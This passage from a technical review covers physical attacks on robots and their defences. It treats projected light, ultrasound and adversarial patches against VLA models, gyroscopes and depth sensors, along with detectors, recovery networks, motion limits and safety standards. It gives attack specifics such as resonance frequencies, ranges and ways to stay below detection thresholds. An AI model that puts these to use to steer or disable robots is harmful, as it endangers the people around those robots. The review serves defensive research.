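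Ten trials give imprecise estimates. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%. By the usual 95% standard, 0/10 is therefore compatible with any true rate from 0 to 31%, and 1/10 with any rate from 0.3% to 45%.

Even with only ten trials, chance can't explain π0's failures under projected light. In simulation, its lowest success rate in any group of tasks at the strongest setting was 77%. If that were its true rate on the arm, at most one success in ten trials would happen about once in 70,000 sets of ten. The smaller differences are less certain. π0's drop from ten successes to six under electromagnetic stripes could be partly chance, and OpenVLA's drop from five to three under the added command is no evidence of an effect.

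The mismatch has several possible causes. The arm's task wasn't one of the LIBERO tasks, and the models had learned it from only an hour of demonstrations. The simulation added projected light as a flat layer over the camera image, whereas real light falls on objects, reflects off them and changes the camera's exposure. The physical attacks may also have been stronger than the simulated ones, because the researchers used settings they had found in simulation, and a laser image that makes up 90% of a blend doesn't correspond to a particular laser power. They also don't say which of the two cameras they attacked, or whether those cameras have the stabilisation that the ultrasound attack depends on.

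During the attacks, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. The paper gives no counts of these outcomes, so it doesn't show how often a failure was dangerous.

### Why some models withstood more

OpenVLA takes one camera image as input and no joint readings. *MemoryVLA* (2025) notes that the published LIBERO results for π0 and π0-FAST also rely on a wrist camera and readings of the robot's position. Lu and colleagues attribute the resilience of both models to the extra cameras, and that of OpenVLA-OFT to the extra cameras and the joint positions.

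A second camera can help if it still has a clear view. But the paper doesn't say whether the simulated attacks corrupted one image or both, and the researchers didn't test any model with its second camera or joint readings removed. The models also differ in training and design, so comparing them can't show how much either input helps.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) provides better evidence from coloured spotlight attacks on two other VLA models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Both models used two cameras and joint readings. On a small real arm, the spotlight cut SmolVLA's success rate at putting a red ball in a bin from 67.5% to zero in 40 trials, which puts the true rate below about 9%. π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 25%. Two cameras are therefore not enough protection when the same light changes both views.

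Joint readings give a model the arm's position but not the block's. They would be most useful to a model that has memorised where objects usually are, as Lu and colleagues suggest π0 and π0-FAST may have done. LIBERO makes this memorisation easy because its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found strong signs of memorisation. When they removed a bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood. When they moved objects further than in the standard tests, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero.

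Memorisation could explain why the simulated attacks had so little effect on π0, but it does not explain their large effect on OpenVLA, which also memorised movements. π0 may be better able to follow a memorised movement without a clear image because its joint readings show how far through the movement it is, while OpenVLA has to infer this from the image. However, π0's success rate fell to 18% when the instruction was "None", which counts against this explanation because the scene alone identifies the task in three of the four groups. Moving the objects and blurring the images at the same time would test the explanation directly.

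The measured effect of light also depends on how researchers simulate it. Watanabe and colleagues put their spotlight inside the simulated scene, where it lit surfaces and cast shadows. They searched for the most harmful colour, height, brightness and beam width, and OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO's spatial tasks fell to 1.6%, compared with 59.4% under the strong flat overlay in *Phantom Menace*. Some of that difference comes from the search, but even random spotlights reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 58–89%, depending on the group of tasks, to 8–22%.

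This makes it unclear whether such results reveal a security weakness or just a model that can't cope with unfamiliar conditions. Watanabe and colleagues favour the second explanation. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models under modest changes to conditions such as lighting, camera position and sensor noise, and performance fell from 95% to below 30%. Lu and colleagues didn't try an ordinary lamp for comparison, so their arm might also have failed under a harmless change of lighting, though an arm that fails so easily would still be easy to attack.

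### Training on corrupted images

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training by corrupting 30% of the training data with the six camera attacks at random strengths. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates under medium-strength attacks before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Projected light | 42% | 45% |
| Laser stripes | 24% | 68% |
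| Electromagnetic stripes | 43% | 62% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4% | 16% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% |

The training helped most against ultrasound blur and laser stripes. It helped least against projected light, where the success rate on the long tasks fell from 14.0% to 11.8%. Truncation also remained a serious problem, perhaps because it removes rows of the picture, which training cannot recover, and shifts the rest.

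The average success rate on clean tasks fell by 1.4 percentage points across all four models. The paper gives the average loss as about 3%, which matches the loss of about 3 percentage points for OpenVLA alone. The largest drop was on π0's long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%.

Lu and colleagues tested the retrained models against the same six kinds of attack used in training, although they describe the training as protection against unfamiliar disturbances. They report no trials of the retrained models on the real arm, and the training did not cover the microphone attacks.

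Clean-task scores can also fail to show that a model has become worse at telling colours apart. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours, and it then withstood the spotlight in LIBERO. Its success rate on clean tasks hardly changed in two groups of tasks and fell from 58.4% to 50.2% on the long tasks. But it did about as well on black-and-white images as on colour ones, because LIBERO rarely requires a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour. When the model had to choose between a red ball and a blue one on the real arm, it succeeded 48.8% of the time under normal light, compared with 78.8% for the model without this training. About 90% of its failures came from picking up the wrong ball.

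The researchers fixed this by varying brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness during training, but not hue. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same training barely helped π0.5 choose the right ball under normal light, which it had done poorly from the start. *Phantom Menace* includes no such colour test, although its training data contained purple and other coloured stripes.

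### Coloured light and vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or matches them with text, but doesn't control movement. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a semi-transparent coloured triangle to each of 300 photographs. Each triangle covered at most about 5% of the picture. A search algorithm adjusted its position, size, shape and colour to make the correct label less likely, using the model's output but not its internals.

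Four versions of CLIP, which matches images with labels, correctly identified 93 to 98% of the clean photographs but 11 to 36% of those with the triangles. In six larger models that describe images and answer questions about them, scores for correct answers fell by 38 to 57 percentage points on the altered photographs.

There is much less evidence from physical tests. Zhao and colleagues projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. They show selected examples of the models' mistakes, such as identifying a backpack as a vase, but give no overall success rate. OpenAI's version of CLIP, the most vulnerable in the digital tests, was among the more resistant in the physical ones.

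VLA models use similar image encoders, so a small patch of light could plausibly corrupt a robot's actions too. But a wrong label doesn't necessarily cause a wrong movement. If a model mistakes a mug for a vase, the arm may still reach for it correctly, because the mug is in the same place in the picture.

A robot's camera also moves, whereas the searches in this study fitted each triangle to a single photograph or fixed view. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that errors can grow as a robot's actions change what its camera sees, which in turn affects its next actions. But a new view can also weaken the attack, because the light then appears at a different angle and in a different part of the picture.

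## What keeps a false reading from becoming a dangerous movement?

Engineers can add protection at each stage from the sensor to the motors. A housing or filter can keep some false signals out of the sensor's output, software can compare that output with other information, and a safety controller can limit what the motors do. Limits on the motors are the most dependable protection against violent movements because they work even if nothing detects the attack, but they do much less against wrong movements that are slow and gentle.

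### Keeping sound away from the chip

The earliest defence is a housing that absorbs ultrasound before it reaches the gyroscope. The false rotation is proportional to the sound pressure, so weakening the sound by 20 decibels reduces the false rotation to a tenth. An attacker could make up for this by using a more powerful speaker or moving to a tenth of the distance. Son and colleagues estimated a range of 37.58 metres for a military-style loudspeaker, which this housing would reduce to about 3.8 metres.

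A soft mount under the chip can also help, because sound vibrations reach the chip through the robot's body. But Jeong and colleagues point out that shielding can cause heating problems, and that changing the chip's circuit, another proposed defence, can create an unintended resonance. All these measures require new hardware, so a manufacturer can't add them to existing robots with a software update.

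### Filtering before and after sampling

An analogue filter weakens fast vibrations in the voltage before the converter samples it. The simplest kind passes a fraction

1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²)

of an oscillation at frequency f, where f_c is the filter's cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of 100 Hz, it passes 99.9% of a genuine 5 Hz movement but only 2% of a 5,000 Hz vibration. This suits accelerometers, in which the false signal is still fast at this stage. But even 2% of a strong vibration can matter. Jeong and colleagues simulated accelerometer vibrations with a peak of 90 metres per second squared. This filter would let through 1.8, nearly a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.

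Gyroscopes are harder to protect with a filter. The chip multiplies the incoming signal by its driving signal, which can turn ultrasound into a slow oscillation before the filter acts. In three of the six gyroscopes that Jeong and colleagues measured, the false signal oscillated at less than 20 Hz. A filter that removed those signals would also remove signals from real motion.

Lowering the cut-off also delays the readings. For slow movements, the simple filter adds a delay of about 1/(2πf_c), which is 32 milliseconds when the cut-off f_c is 5 Hz. The simulated drone in Jeong and colleagues' tests could tolerate a delay of only 24 milliseconds in its gyroscope readings.

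A software filter acts only after sampling. If aliasing has already turned the vibration into a slow oscillation, a filter that removed that oscillation would also remove real rocking at the same frequency, and the robot would stop correcting for the rocking.

### Sampling at unpredictable times

To bias a reading steadily in one direction, an attacker relies on the converter sampling the vibration at regular intervals. Randomised sampling makes the intervals unpredictable. Suppose the converter takes reading number i at time i/Fs + rᵢ, where Fs is the average sampling rate and rᵢ is a small random delay. A vibration of strength A and frequency F then contributes

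A·sin(2πF·i/Fs + 2πF·rᵢ + φ).

If readings are delayed by random amounts spread evenly over one full cycle of the vibration, each reading is equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, so the false signal averages zero. One cycle of a 5,000 Hz vibration lasts 200 microseconds. A real 1 Hz movement changes by at most 0.13% of its peak in that time, so the delays hardly affect accuracy.

The vibration still affects the individual readings, which now scatter with a standard deviation of A/√2, where A is the vibration's peak acceleration. A peak of 80 metres per second squared gives a standard deviation of about 57. In Jeong and colleagues' simulations, a standard deviation of 35.4 was enough to crash both modelled drones.

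Randomised sampling keeps an attacker from controlling a sensor's readings but still lets them disrupt those readings, as Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues note in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019). Jeong and colleagues found that it made their drone easier to crash, because random delays spread the false signal across many frequencies, just as accidental timing errors do. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a wheeled robot that can stop when its readings become erratic, but it is a poor one for a drone.

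### Comparing a reading with the laws of motion

Software can also check whether a reading makes physical sense. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has. For example, if a drone's rotors produce a torque M about an axis with moment of inertia I, its rotation rate about that axis should change by approximately MΔt/I in a short time Δt. If the rotors are producing no net torque but the gyroscope shows a sudden spin, either something has hit the drone or the reading is false.

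SAVIOR, a detection system from 2020, works this way. Its developers wrote down the equations of motion for a drone and a small self-driving car, then used recorded journeys to estimate the unknown constants. As the vehicle moves, the software predicts each sensor reading from the motor commands and earlier readings. It then adds up the differences:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b).

The detector compares each sensor reading with its prediction, subtracts an allowance for normal error from the difference, and adds the result to a running total that starts at zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a set threshold. Suppose the allowance is 1 degree per second and the threshold is 10. A difference of 3 degrees per second adds 2 to the total with each reading, so the total passes 10 on the sixth reading, or after 24 milliseconds at 250 readings a second.

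In tests with false gyroscope readings, SAVIOR detected nearly every attack with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector, which used simpler linear equations, had a false-alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. SAVIOR took 0.2 seconds to detect a falsified GPS position and 0.1 seconds to detect false images of the line that the car was following. The developers inserted all the false data through software, so these times don't include the effects of real sound or light on the sensors.

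An attacker who knows the allowance can stay below it. In the example above, a constant difference of 1 degree per second never raises the total, but the robot's heading would be off by 60 degrees after a minute if nothing else corrected it. SAVIOR's developers simulated this kind of attack by falsifying a drone's altitude as much as possible without causing an alarm. The drone crashed with the older detector, but with SAVIOR it drifted slightly and recovered after the attack.

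Wind is a problem for such a system because it moves the drone in ways that the motor commands don't explain. Gusts caused false alarms in simulation, but adding a wind sensor to the model prevented these alarms. A robot arm that picks up an unexpectedly heavy object would pose a similar problem.

### Comparing two sensors

Tharayil and colleagues compared the gyroscope with the magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. The field stays still when a device turns, so from the device's point of view it turns the other way. If B is the measured field and ω the device's rotation, then

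dB/dt = −ω × B.

Suppose the magnetic field is 50 microteslas and the gyroscope shows a rotation of 20 degrees per second (0.35 radians per second) about an axis at right angles to the field. The magnetometer reading should then change by about 17.5 microteslas per second. If it doesn't change, one of the two sensors is wrong.

A false rotation about the direction of the magnetic field causes no mismatch, because the right-hand side of the equation is zero for any rotation about that axis. In northern Europe the field points steeply downwards, so a false turn about the vertical axis is harder to detect than most false tilts.

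The software measures the mismatch repeatedly and raises an alarm if 80% of the values in a short window are above a threshold. On two phones, it classified 97 to 99% of cases correctly, with windows of one to five seconds. It was correct 95.7% of the time on a small circuit board that turned a motor as a balancing scooter would, but only 74.4% of the time on recordings from an iPhone.

These percentages combine missed attacks and false alarms. If a detector with one-second windows wrongly flagged 2% of normal windows, it would raise 72 false alarms an hour. A robot that stopped every time would be almost useless, so even high test accuracy can be too low for continuous use.

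The delay is also long for some robots. The calculation takes only about a tenth of a millisecond, but the software first has to collect a window of readings. An object in free fall drops 4.9 metres in one second, and the drone that Son and colleagues attacked was flying at a height of little more than one metre.

A mismatch doesn't show which sensor's reading is false. Tharayil and colleagues suggest combining this check with another that looks for unusual patterns in each sensor's readings. The first version of that second check was highly accurate on recordings, but in a live test on a phone it often raised false alarms and missed attacks. A revised version reached about 98% accuracy. The second check still can't detect an attacker who makes a sensor repeat its readings from an earlier normal movement, because those readings contain nothing unusual.

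The two sensors are also not completely independent. A magnetic coil can falsify the magnetometer's readings, and Tharayil and colleagues found that a magnetic field alternating at about 27,000 Hz also slightly disturbed one phone's gyroscope. They suspect the field made a metal cover vibrate. They could use the field to disrupt the gyroscope but not to control it.

### Recovering the true motion

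A drone that detects an attack can still crash. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) report in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* that their recovery method prevented crashes on six vehicle systems, including a real drone and a rover. According to Jeong and colleagues, however, the method can replace a gyroscope's readings for only a few seconds and needs other sensors unaffected by the attack.

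Jeong and colleagues designed UNROCKER to let a drone finish its journey during a continuous attack, even if the attacker disturbs all its motion sensors. The system treats the false signal as noise and tries to remove it with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network whose first half compresses a noisy signal into a smaller set of numbers and whose second half reconstructs a clean signal from them.

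Training it required pairs of readings that were identical except for the false signal. The researchers flew two simulated drones, the 3DR Iris and 3DR Solo, around a 1.33-kilometre course with seven waypoints. A real control board ran the flight software, so the data contained realistic timing errors. During each flight, they recorded the true readings and a copy with a false oscillation added. This gave them about 32 million pairs, and they trained a separate network for each drone, sensor and axis. Each network takes in the latest 256 readings, about one second of motion.

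The table gives the standard deviation of the errors before and after recovery. The first three rows show the strongest false signals. All the gyroscope figures are for one axis. The network only processed the readings, and the drones did not use its output to fly.

| Test | Gyroscope error (degrees per second) | Accelerometer error (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Iris | 162 → 0.7 | 56.6 → 0.3 |
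| Simulated Solo | 162 → 17 | 56.6 → 0.3 |
| Recording of a real flight, false signal added | 162 → 5.7 | 56.6 → 4.1 |
| Real sound, control board on a table | 84 → 1.4 | 2.4 → 0.9 |
| Real sound, drone in flight | 41 → 2.5 | Not tested |

Conventional filters left larger errors on the simulated Iris. The best of the three, a Wiener filter, reduced the gyroscope error to about 6 degrees per second, but the drone still crashed. UNROCKER left an error of 17 degrees per second on the Solo, so a large reduction in error does not by itself show that a drone can fly on the recovered readings.

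The researchers tested this by feeding the recovered readings back to the control board during simulated flights. With accelerometer recovery, the attacked drone visited every waypoint, but it crashed without recovery. With gyroscope recovery, the drone flew briefly before its readings began to swing and it crashed.

The gyroscope recovery was too slow because the network ran on a separate computer, and sending data to and from it took 30 milliseconds. The drone could tolerate a delay of only 24 milliseconds for the gyroscope, compared with 2.8 seconds for the accelerometer. At 5 Hz, a 30-millisecond delay is a phase lag of 54 degrees, so each correction arrives after the drone's motion has changed. Jeong and colleagues confirmed the cause by delaying clean gyroscope readings by the same amount, which produced similar swings. They expect a computer on board the drone to solve the problem,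 but they did not test one.

The test in real flight shows that the UNROCKER network can clean up real data, but not that it can keep a drone in the air. The researchers attached a speaker 10 centimetres from the control board of a drone with two IMUs. The sound disturbed the gyroscope in the first IMU, while the drone flew using the second, which resonated at a different frequency. After the flight, they ran the disturbed readings through UNROCKER and compared the result with the readings from the second gyroscope.

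A spare gyroscope with a different resonance is useful and much simpler than a neural network, but an attacker might play two tones at once. The accelerometers in the two IMUs tested had similar resonances and responded to the same sound, so a second IMU doesn't necessarily provide an independent measurement.

Jeong and colleagues also tested UNROCKER on false signals unlike those in its training, with the frequency shifted by 100 Hz or the strength slowly varied. It still removed most of the error. They did not optimise a signal to defeat the network, and they argue that an attacker would find it very hard to produce a slow, steady false rotation in a flying drone. Gao and colleagues, however, produced one with a device attached to the drone. If a network receives only one sensor's readings, a steady false rotation of a few degrees per second looks like an ordinary turn.

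### Second sensors for distance

A second depth sensor helps most when the same light can't cause false readings in both. The table compares common pairs based on how the sensors work, not on experiments with each pair.

| Pair of sensors | Could one light source falsify both? |
|---|---|
| Two stereo cameras facing the same way | Yes, if the light enters both pairs of lenses |
| Stereo matching with and without projected infrared dots | Yes, because both use the same cameras and the same matching |
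| Stereo camera and infrared time-of-flight camera | Possibly. A lamp that also emits infrared could blind both, but a matching false distance would need correctly timed flicker |
| Stereo camera and lidar | Unlikely with a steady lamp, because the lidar needs pulses at its own wavelength |
| Stereo camera and ultrasonic rangefinder | No, but sound could interfere with the rangefinder |
| Stereo camera and contact sensor | No, but the contact sensor responds only after the robot touches something |

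How a robot combines its sensor readings matters as much as which sensors it has. Suppose a person is 1 metre away, and an attacker makes the camera report 10 metres while the lidar correctly reports 1. A robot that averages the two readings gets 5.5 metres and keeps moving, while one that stops if either sensor reports a nearby obstacle stays safe.

That cautious rule makes it easier for an attacker to stop the robot unnecessarily, because deceiving one sensor is enough. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent many false stops, but blinding one sensor could then hide a person. Near people, a false stop is usually a better risk than failing to detect someone.

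Software that combines sensors in more complicated ways can still fail when only one of them is attacked. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) falsified only the GPS signal in systems that locate a self-driving car from several sensors. Their method for choosing the attack's settings reached average success rates above 80% for both attack goals.

A single sensor's data may also contain evidence of an attack. A solid object blocks a lidar's view of whatever is behind it, so points that appear directly behind a nearby car may be false. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* proposes countermeasures against false vehicles, one of which, SVF, reduced the average success rate of attacks to about 2.3%. These countermeasures don't address jamming that removes real objects from the data.

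### Limits on speed, force and workspace

A safety controller can sit between a learned policy and the motors and restrict every command, whatever the policy's reason for producing it. To limit speed, it leaves the direction of a command v unchanged and scales down its size:

v(allowed) = v × min(1, v(max)/|v|).

If a false image leads the policy to command a speed of 1 metre per second, but a cap limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second, the arm moves 25 millimetres in a tenth of a second instead of 100. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is a sixteenth as large. If the moving parts behave like a mass of 10 kilograms, the energy falls from 5 joules to about 0.3.

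A slower arm also stops sooner. If the controller takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow the arm at a rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the arm takes 350 millimetres to stop from full speed but only about 41 millimetres from the capped speed.

A force limit stops or reverses the arm when it pushes too hard against something. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a permitted region. Engineers can enforce this limit with a physical end stop, which doesn't depend on sensors or software, or with software that calculates the arm's position from its joints. The software has to begin braking at least one stopping distance before the boundary.

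These limits are most useful when they rely on sensors other than the one under attack. A patch or a projector can fool the camera without affecting the sensors in the arm's joints, so a speed cap based on those sensors still works. A system that slows the arm only when a camera or lidar detects a nearby person is more vulnerable, because an attacker might use light to prevent that detection.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the half second an arm might take to stop, so the arm has to start slowing while the person is at least that far away. If a false reading puts the person 2 metres away when the real distance is 0.8 metres, the arm starts slowing too late. The cap on its speed would still limit the impact.

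A protective stop halts the machine when it exceeds a limit or when another safety device triggers. The stop should act directly on the motors, bypassing the policy. Stopping is usually safe for an arm with brakes, but a drone or a two-wheeled balancing robot falls if its motors are cut. These machines need another fallback, such as a controlled landing or a fold-out support, and a landing still requires some reliable information about tilt.

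### Wrong actions within the limits

A speed cap may have no effect on a VLA model under attack. In the earlier example, OpenVLA could move a gripper by up to 2 centimetres per action along each axis, at six actions a second. That is 120 millimetres per second along one axis, or about 208 with all three axes at their maximum. A patch could therefore send the arm in the worst possible direction without reaching a cap of 250 millimetres per second.

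A workspace limit could still stop the arm from reaching beyond the table, and a force limit could stop it from pressing on a person's hand. Neither would stop it from pouring out the wrong bottle or putting a part in the wrong place.

The most serious omission in a force limit may be the object in the gripper, because a limit that protects people from the bare gripper may not protect them from what it holds. Huang and colleagues used a printed patch to make an arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot, and the arm could have done so slowly and gently. If a limit allows 10 newtons, that force produces a pressure of 100 kilopascals when spread over a square centimetre of a blunt gripper. On a tenth of a square millimetre at the tip of a knife, it produces 100 megapascals, a thousand times as much.

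Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping dangerous objects out of reach or by requiring approval before the robot picks one up. Software could also check the chosen object against the instruction, as defences built into some VLA models do. But if the check uses the same camera image, the attacker may be able to defeat it too. A weight sensor or a barcode reader would provide separate evidence, but only for objects that differ in weight or carry a code.

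Limits also can't make a robot act, so they do nothing against attacks such as FreezeVLA that make it stand still.

### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its latest edition came out in February 2025. The contents list of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes protective stops, speed-limit monitoring, and mechanical and software limits on movement. It also includes force limits and distance monitoring for robots that work alongside people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

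The new edition also adds cybersecurity, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The contents list has separate headings for cybersecurity, electromagnetic compatibility and fault detection, but none for deliberately falsified measurements. A sensor under attack may show no fault, because it is working normally and sending valid data. The standard's limits on speed, force and movement still help, because they restrict the arm whatever caused the wrong command.

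Part 1 excludes consumer products, airborne robots, medical robots and service robots used around the public, so the drones, scooters and small balancing robots in the sound experiments fall outside it. It also does not apply to robots made before it was published, and many arms now in factories were built to the older edition.

The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine because its safety also depends on the gripper, the task and the surroundings. Part 2 covers complete robot applications and work cells and, according to The Robot Report, emphasizes risk assessment. An assessment could consider whether someone can aim a light at the camera or place a pattern in its view, and whether the arm can reach anything sharp.

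### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its main requirements for manufacturers are due to apply from 20 January 2027, so in October 2026 the directive still governs new machines.

A European Union regulation comes close to describing an attack with light when it requires manufacturers to design machinery so that "external radiation does not interfere with its operation". This wording could cover lasers, projectors and radio interference, and it does not distinguish between accidental and deliberate radiation. It fits ultrasound poorly, because the regulation deals with noise and vibration in separate sections, which concern only what the machine itself produces. It also fits printed patches poorly, because they only reflect the ordinary light in the room.

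The regulation also has a section on "Protection against corruption", which mainly concerns connected devices, software and data. An attacker who causes a false reading with light or sound corrupts none of these in the usual sense, because the attack changes the measurement before it becomes data.

The section on control systems is broader. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, it requires these systems to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. The wording does not specify a method of attack, so it could cover light, sound and printed patterns, but it sets no test for them. A manufacturer would have to judge whether a published laboratory attack is foreseeable where the robot will work, and a court or regulator might later disagree.

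## How practical are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Disrupting a robot with light is practical enough that a crowd with laser pointers may already have done it. Steering one with light, sound or a printed patch is much harder, and for attackers who can hack, the robot's software has often been an easier target.

### What each attack demands

The table compares what researchers have achieved with each kind of attack. No single experiment achieved everything in its column.

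| | Projected light | Sound | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Up to 13 metres at night and about 8 by day against a drone's stereo cameras | 10 centimetres in the drone crashes of 2015, about 4 metres (estimated) for steering a small robot | Anywhere in the camera's view, if the patch looks large enough |
| Line of sight | To the lens, or to a surface the camera watches | Usually, because solid objects block much of the ultrasound | Between the patch and the camera, but the attacker can leave |
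| Moving target | Aimed by hand at a drone flying at 1 metre per second | Controlled readings on a robot moving at up to 0.2 metres per second, but only crashed flying drones | No aiming, but the patch has to stay in view |
| Knowledge | How the camera measures distance | The sensor's resonant frequency, usually found on an identical device | A copy of the model or a close relative |
| Visible to bystanders | Yes, unless it is infrared | The speaker is visible, but people can't hear ultrasound | Yes, though it can pass for a picture or a tablecloth |
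| Best result on a complete machine | Steered a drone from within 3 metres and stopped another from 7 | Set the direction and rough speed of a small balancing robot, and changed a drone's route with a device attached to it | Made a real arm do the attacker's task in about a third of trials |

Cost is rarely the obstacle. In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) put the cost of printed stickers below 100 dollars and equipment for sound attacks on motion sensors between 100 and 1,000 dollars. Devices that inject false lidar points cost more than 1,000 dollars.

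They also class sound attacks as easy to notice, because the speaker has to produce around 110 decibels. That is true for a gyroscope that resonates at 8,000 Hz, since people nearby would hear a piercing whistle, but it is doubtful for the many gyroscopes that resonate near 27,000 Hz, which is too high for people to hear.

### Distance, daylight and angle

In open air, sound from a small source spreads out over a sphere, so at twice the distance the same energy covers four times the area. Energy is proportional to the square of the sound pressure, so the pressure halves, a drop of about 6 decibels (20·log₁₀2). A speaker that produces 110 decibels at 10 centimetres produces 104 at 20 centimetres, 90 at 1 metre and 70 at 10 metres. To have the same effect at 10 metres as at 10 centimetres, the speaker would need 10,000 times the power.

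Air also absorbs ultrasound, by very roughly 0.8 decibels per metre at 27,000 Hz. The 2015 drone study left out absorption when it calculated a range of 37.58 metres for a military-style loudspeaker and a gyroscope with an audible resonance. Xu, Han and colleagues repeat this figure as if it were a test result. At 27,000 Hz, absorption would reduce the range to about 13 metres, assuming the loudspeaker could produce ultrasound that loudly.

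Indoors, walls reflect the sound, so it weakens more slowly with distance. But the reflections create loud and quiet spots less than a centimetre apart, which would make it harder for an attacker to control a moving robot.

Daylight weakens a projected pattern by reducing its contrast. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over 2 square metres of floor adds 1,500 lux. In a room lit at 500 lux, the pattern is four times as bright as the floor around it. In direct sunshine of 100,000 lux, it is only 1.5% brighter, and a camera may not pick it out. Light shone straight into the lens survives daylight better, though the camera's shorter exposure still weakens it.

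The main difficulty with a printed patch is its size in the image. A flat patch seen at an angle θ from straight on covers cos θ times as much of the image, and at twice the distance it covers a quarter as much. A patch that fills 5% of the image from straight ahead fills 2.5% at 60 degrees, and about 0.6% at the same angle from twice as far away. When the patches that Huang and colleagues tested on MolmoAct covered 1.9% of the image, they mostly failed to change what the robot did.

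Adversarial patches can be much less effective outdoors. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, cite stickers that fooled an object detector in 85.9% of video frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. An object detector doesn't control a robot arm, but changes in light, distance and angle also affect patches made for robot models.

### Cars, drones and everything else

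Most of what researchers know about attacks on complete systems comes from studies of cars. Xu, Han and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that traced the effect of a false sensor reading on the vehicle's behaviour, and 38 concerned self-driving cars. Few concerned drones or automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that move goods around factories and warehouses.

Xu, Han and colleagues think many of the attacks on cars might also work on indoor vehicles, since the two share sensors and software functions. But they note that indoor vehicles work without GPS, usually move more slowly and often have cheaper sensors. A slower vehicle does less damage when it crashes but is easier to aim at.

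One research team traced every route from a sensor to a vehicle's movements and counted 103 possible attacks, of which earlier researchers had demonstrated 26. The other 77 are possibilities that no one has confirmed as vulnerabilities in a product. The team developed two new methods to show that some of these were feasible. One used a drone hovering near a car to shift the car's apparent position in lidar data, and the other made a street look like one the vehicle had already visited. They tested both on recorded driving data and in simulation, not on a vehicle.

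Many attacks target one sensor, whereas a finished vehicle often combines several. Combining sensors doesn't guarantee safety, but an attacker who has practised on only one can't assume the same result on the whole vehicle.

A false reading also might not reach the motors. Baidu's driving software ignored 60 false lidar points until researchers arranged them to exploit its neural network, and most simulated drones running PX4 stayed in the air despite large false rotation readings. The review leaves out jamming, partly because it gives the attacker less control. That is reasonable in a study of precise manipulation, but jamming is the easiest effect to achieve in practice.

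The review also excludes robots in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into commands, on the grounds that they were mostly academic and not ready for commercial use. VLA models work this way, so the review's findings provide little evidence about them.

Researchers have tested humanoids even less. Surve and colleagues selected 100 papers from an initial 547 and listed 39 kinds of attack. Their evidence on light, sound and patches comes mainly from car lidars, drones and object detectors, and they infer what the same attacks would do to a humanoid.

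The closest cited test used a four-legged robot, the ANYmal C. Small errors in its motion readings, timed to build on one another, made it fall in 87% of trials. But the researchers added the errors directly to the readings, so the result doesn't show that sound could produce them.

Surve and colleagues also scored three humanoids on security: 79.5% for Agility Robotics' Digit, 48.9% for Unitree's G1 EDU and 39.9% for SoftBank's Pepper. They worked from datasheets and other public documents and did not attack the robots. If several defences work against the same attack, the score combines them as

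coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…,

where each e is the share of the attack that one defence is thought to stop. Two defences rated at 50% therefore count as 75%. This is only right if they fail independently, and two checks that rely on the same dazzled camera would probably fail together. The scores are a way of organising expert judgement, and they give no probability that a real attack would succeed.

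The G1 shows how little testing has been done. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) list an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera, an IMU and two microphones among its sensors. They write that some of these are open to optical and acoustic attacks, but they cite the early studies of car sensors and drones and report no such test on the G1. The concern is plausible, because a related RealSense camera detected obstacles that weren't there in the DoubleStar experiments.

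### A drone over Santiago

The closest thing to a documented attack outside research happened in Santiago, Chile, on 12 November 2019, when protesters pointed dozens of laser beams at a police drone. Stubley (2019) reports in *Protesters use lasers to tackle heavily armed police and bring down drone* that the drone veered out of control and dropped from the sky, "possibly" because of interference with its sensors.

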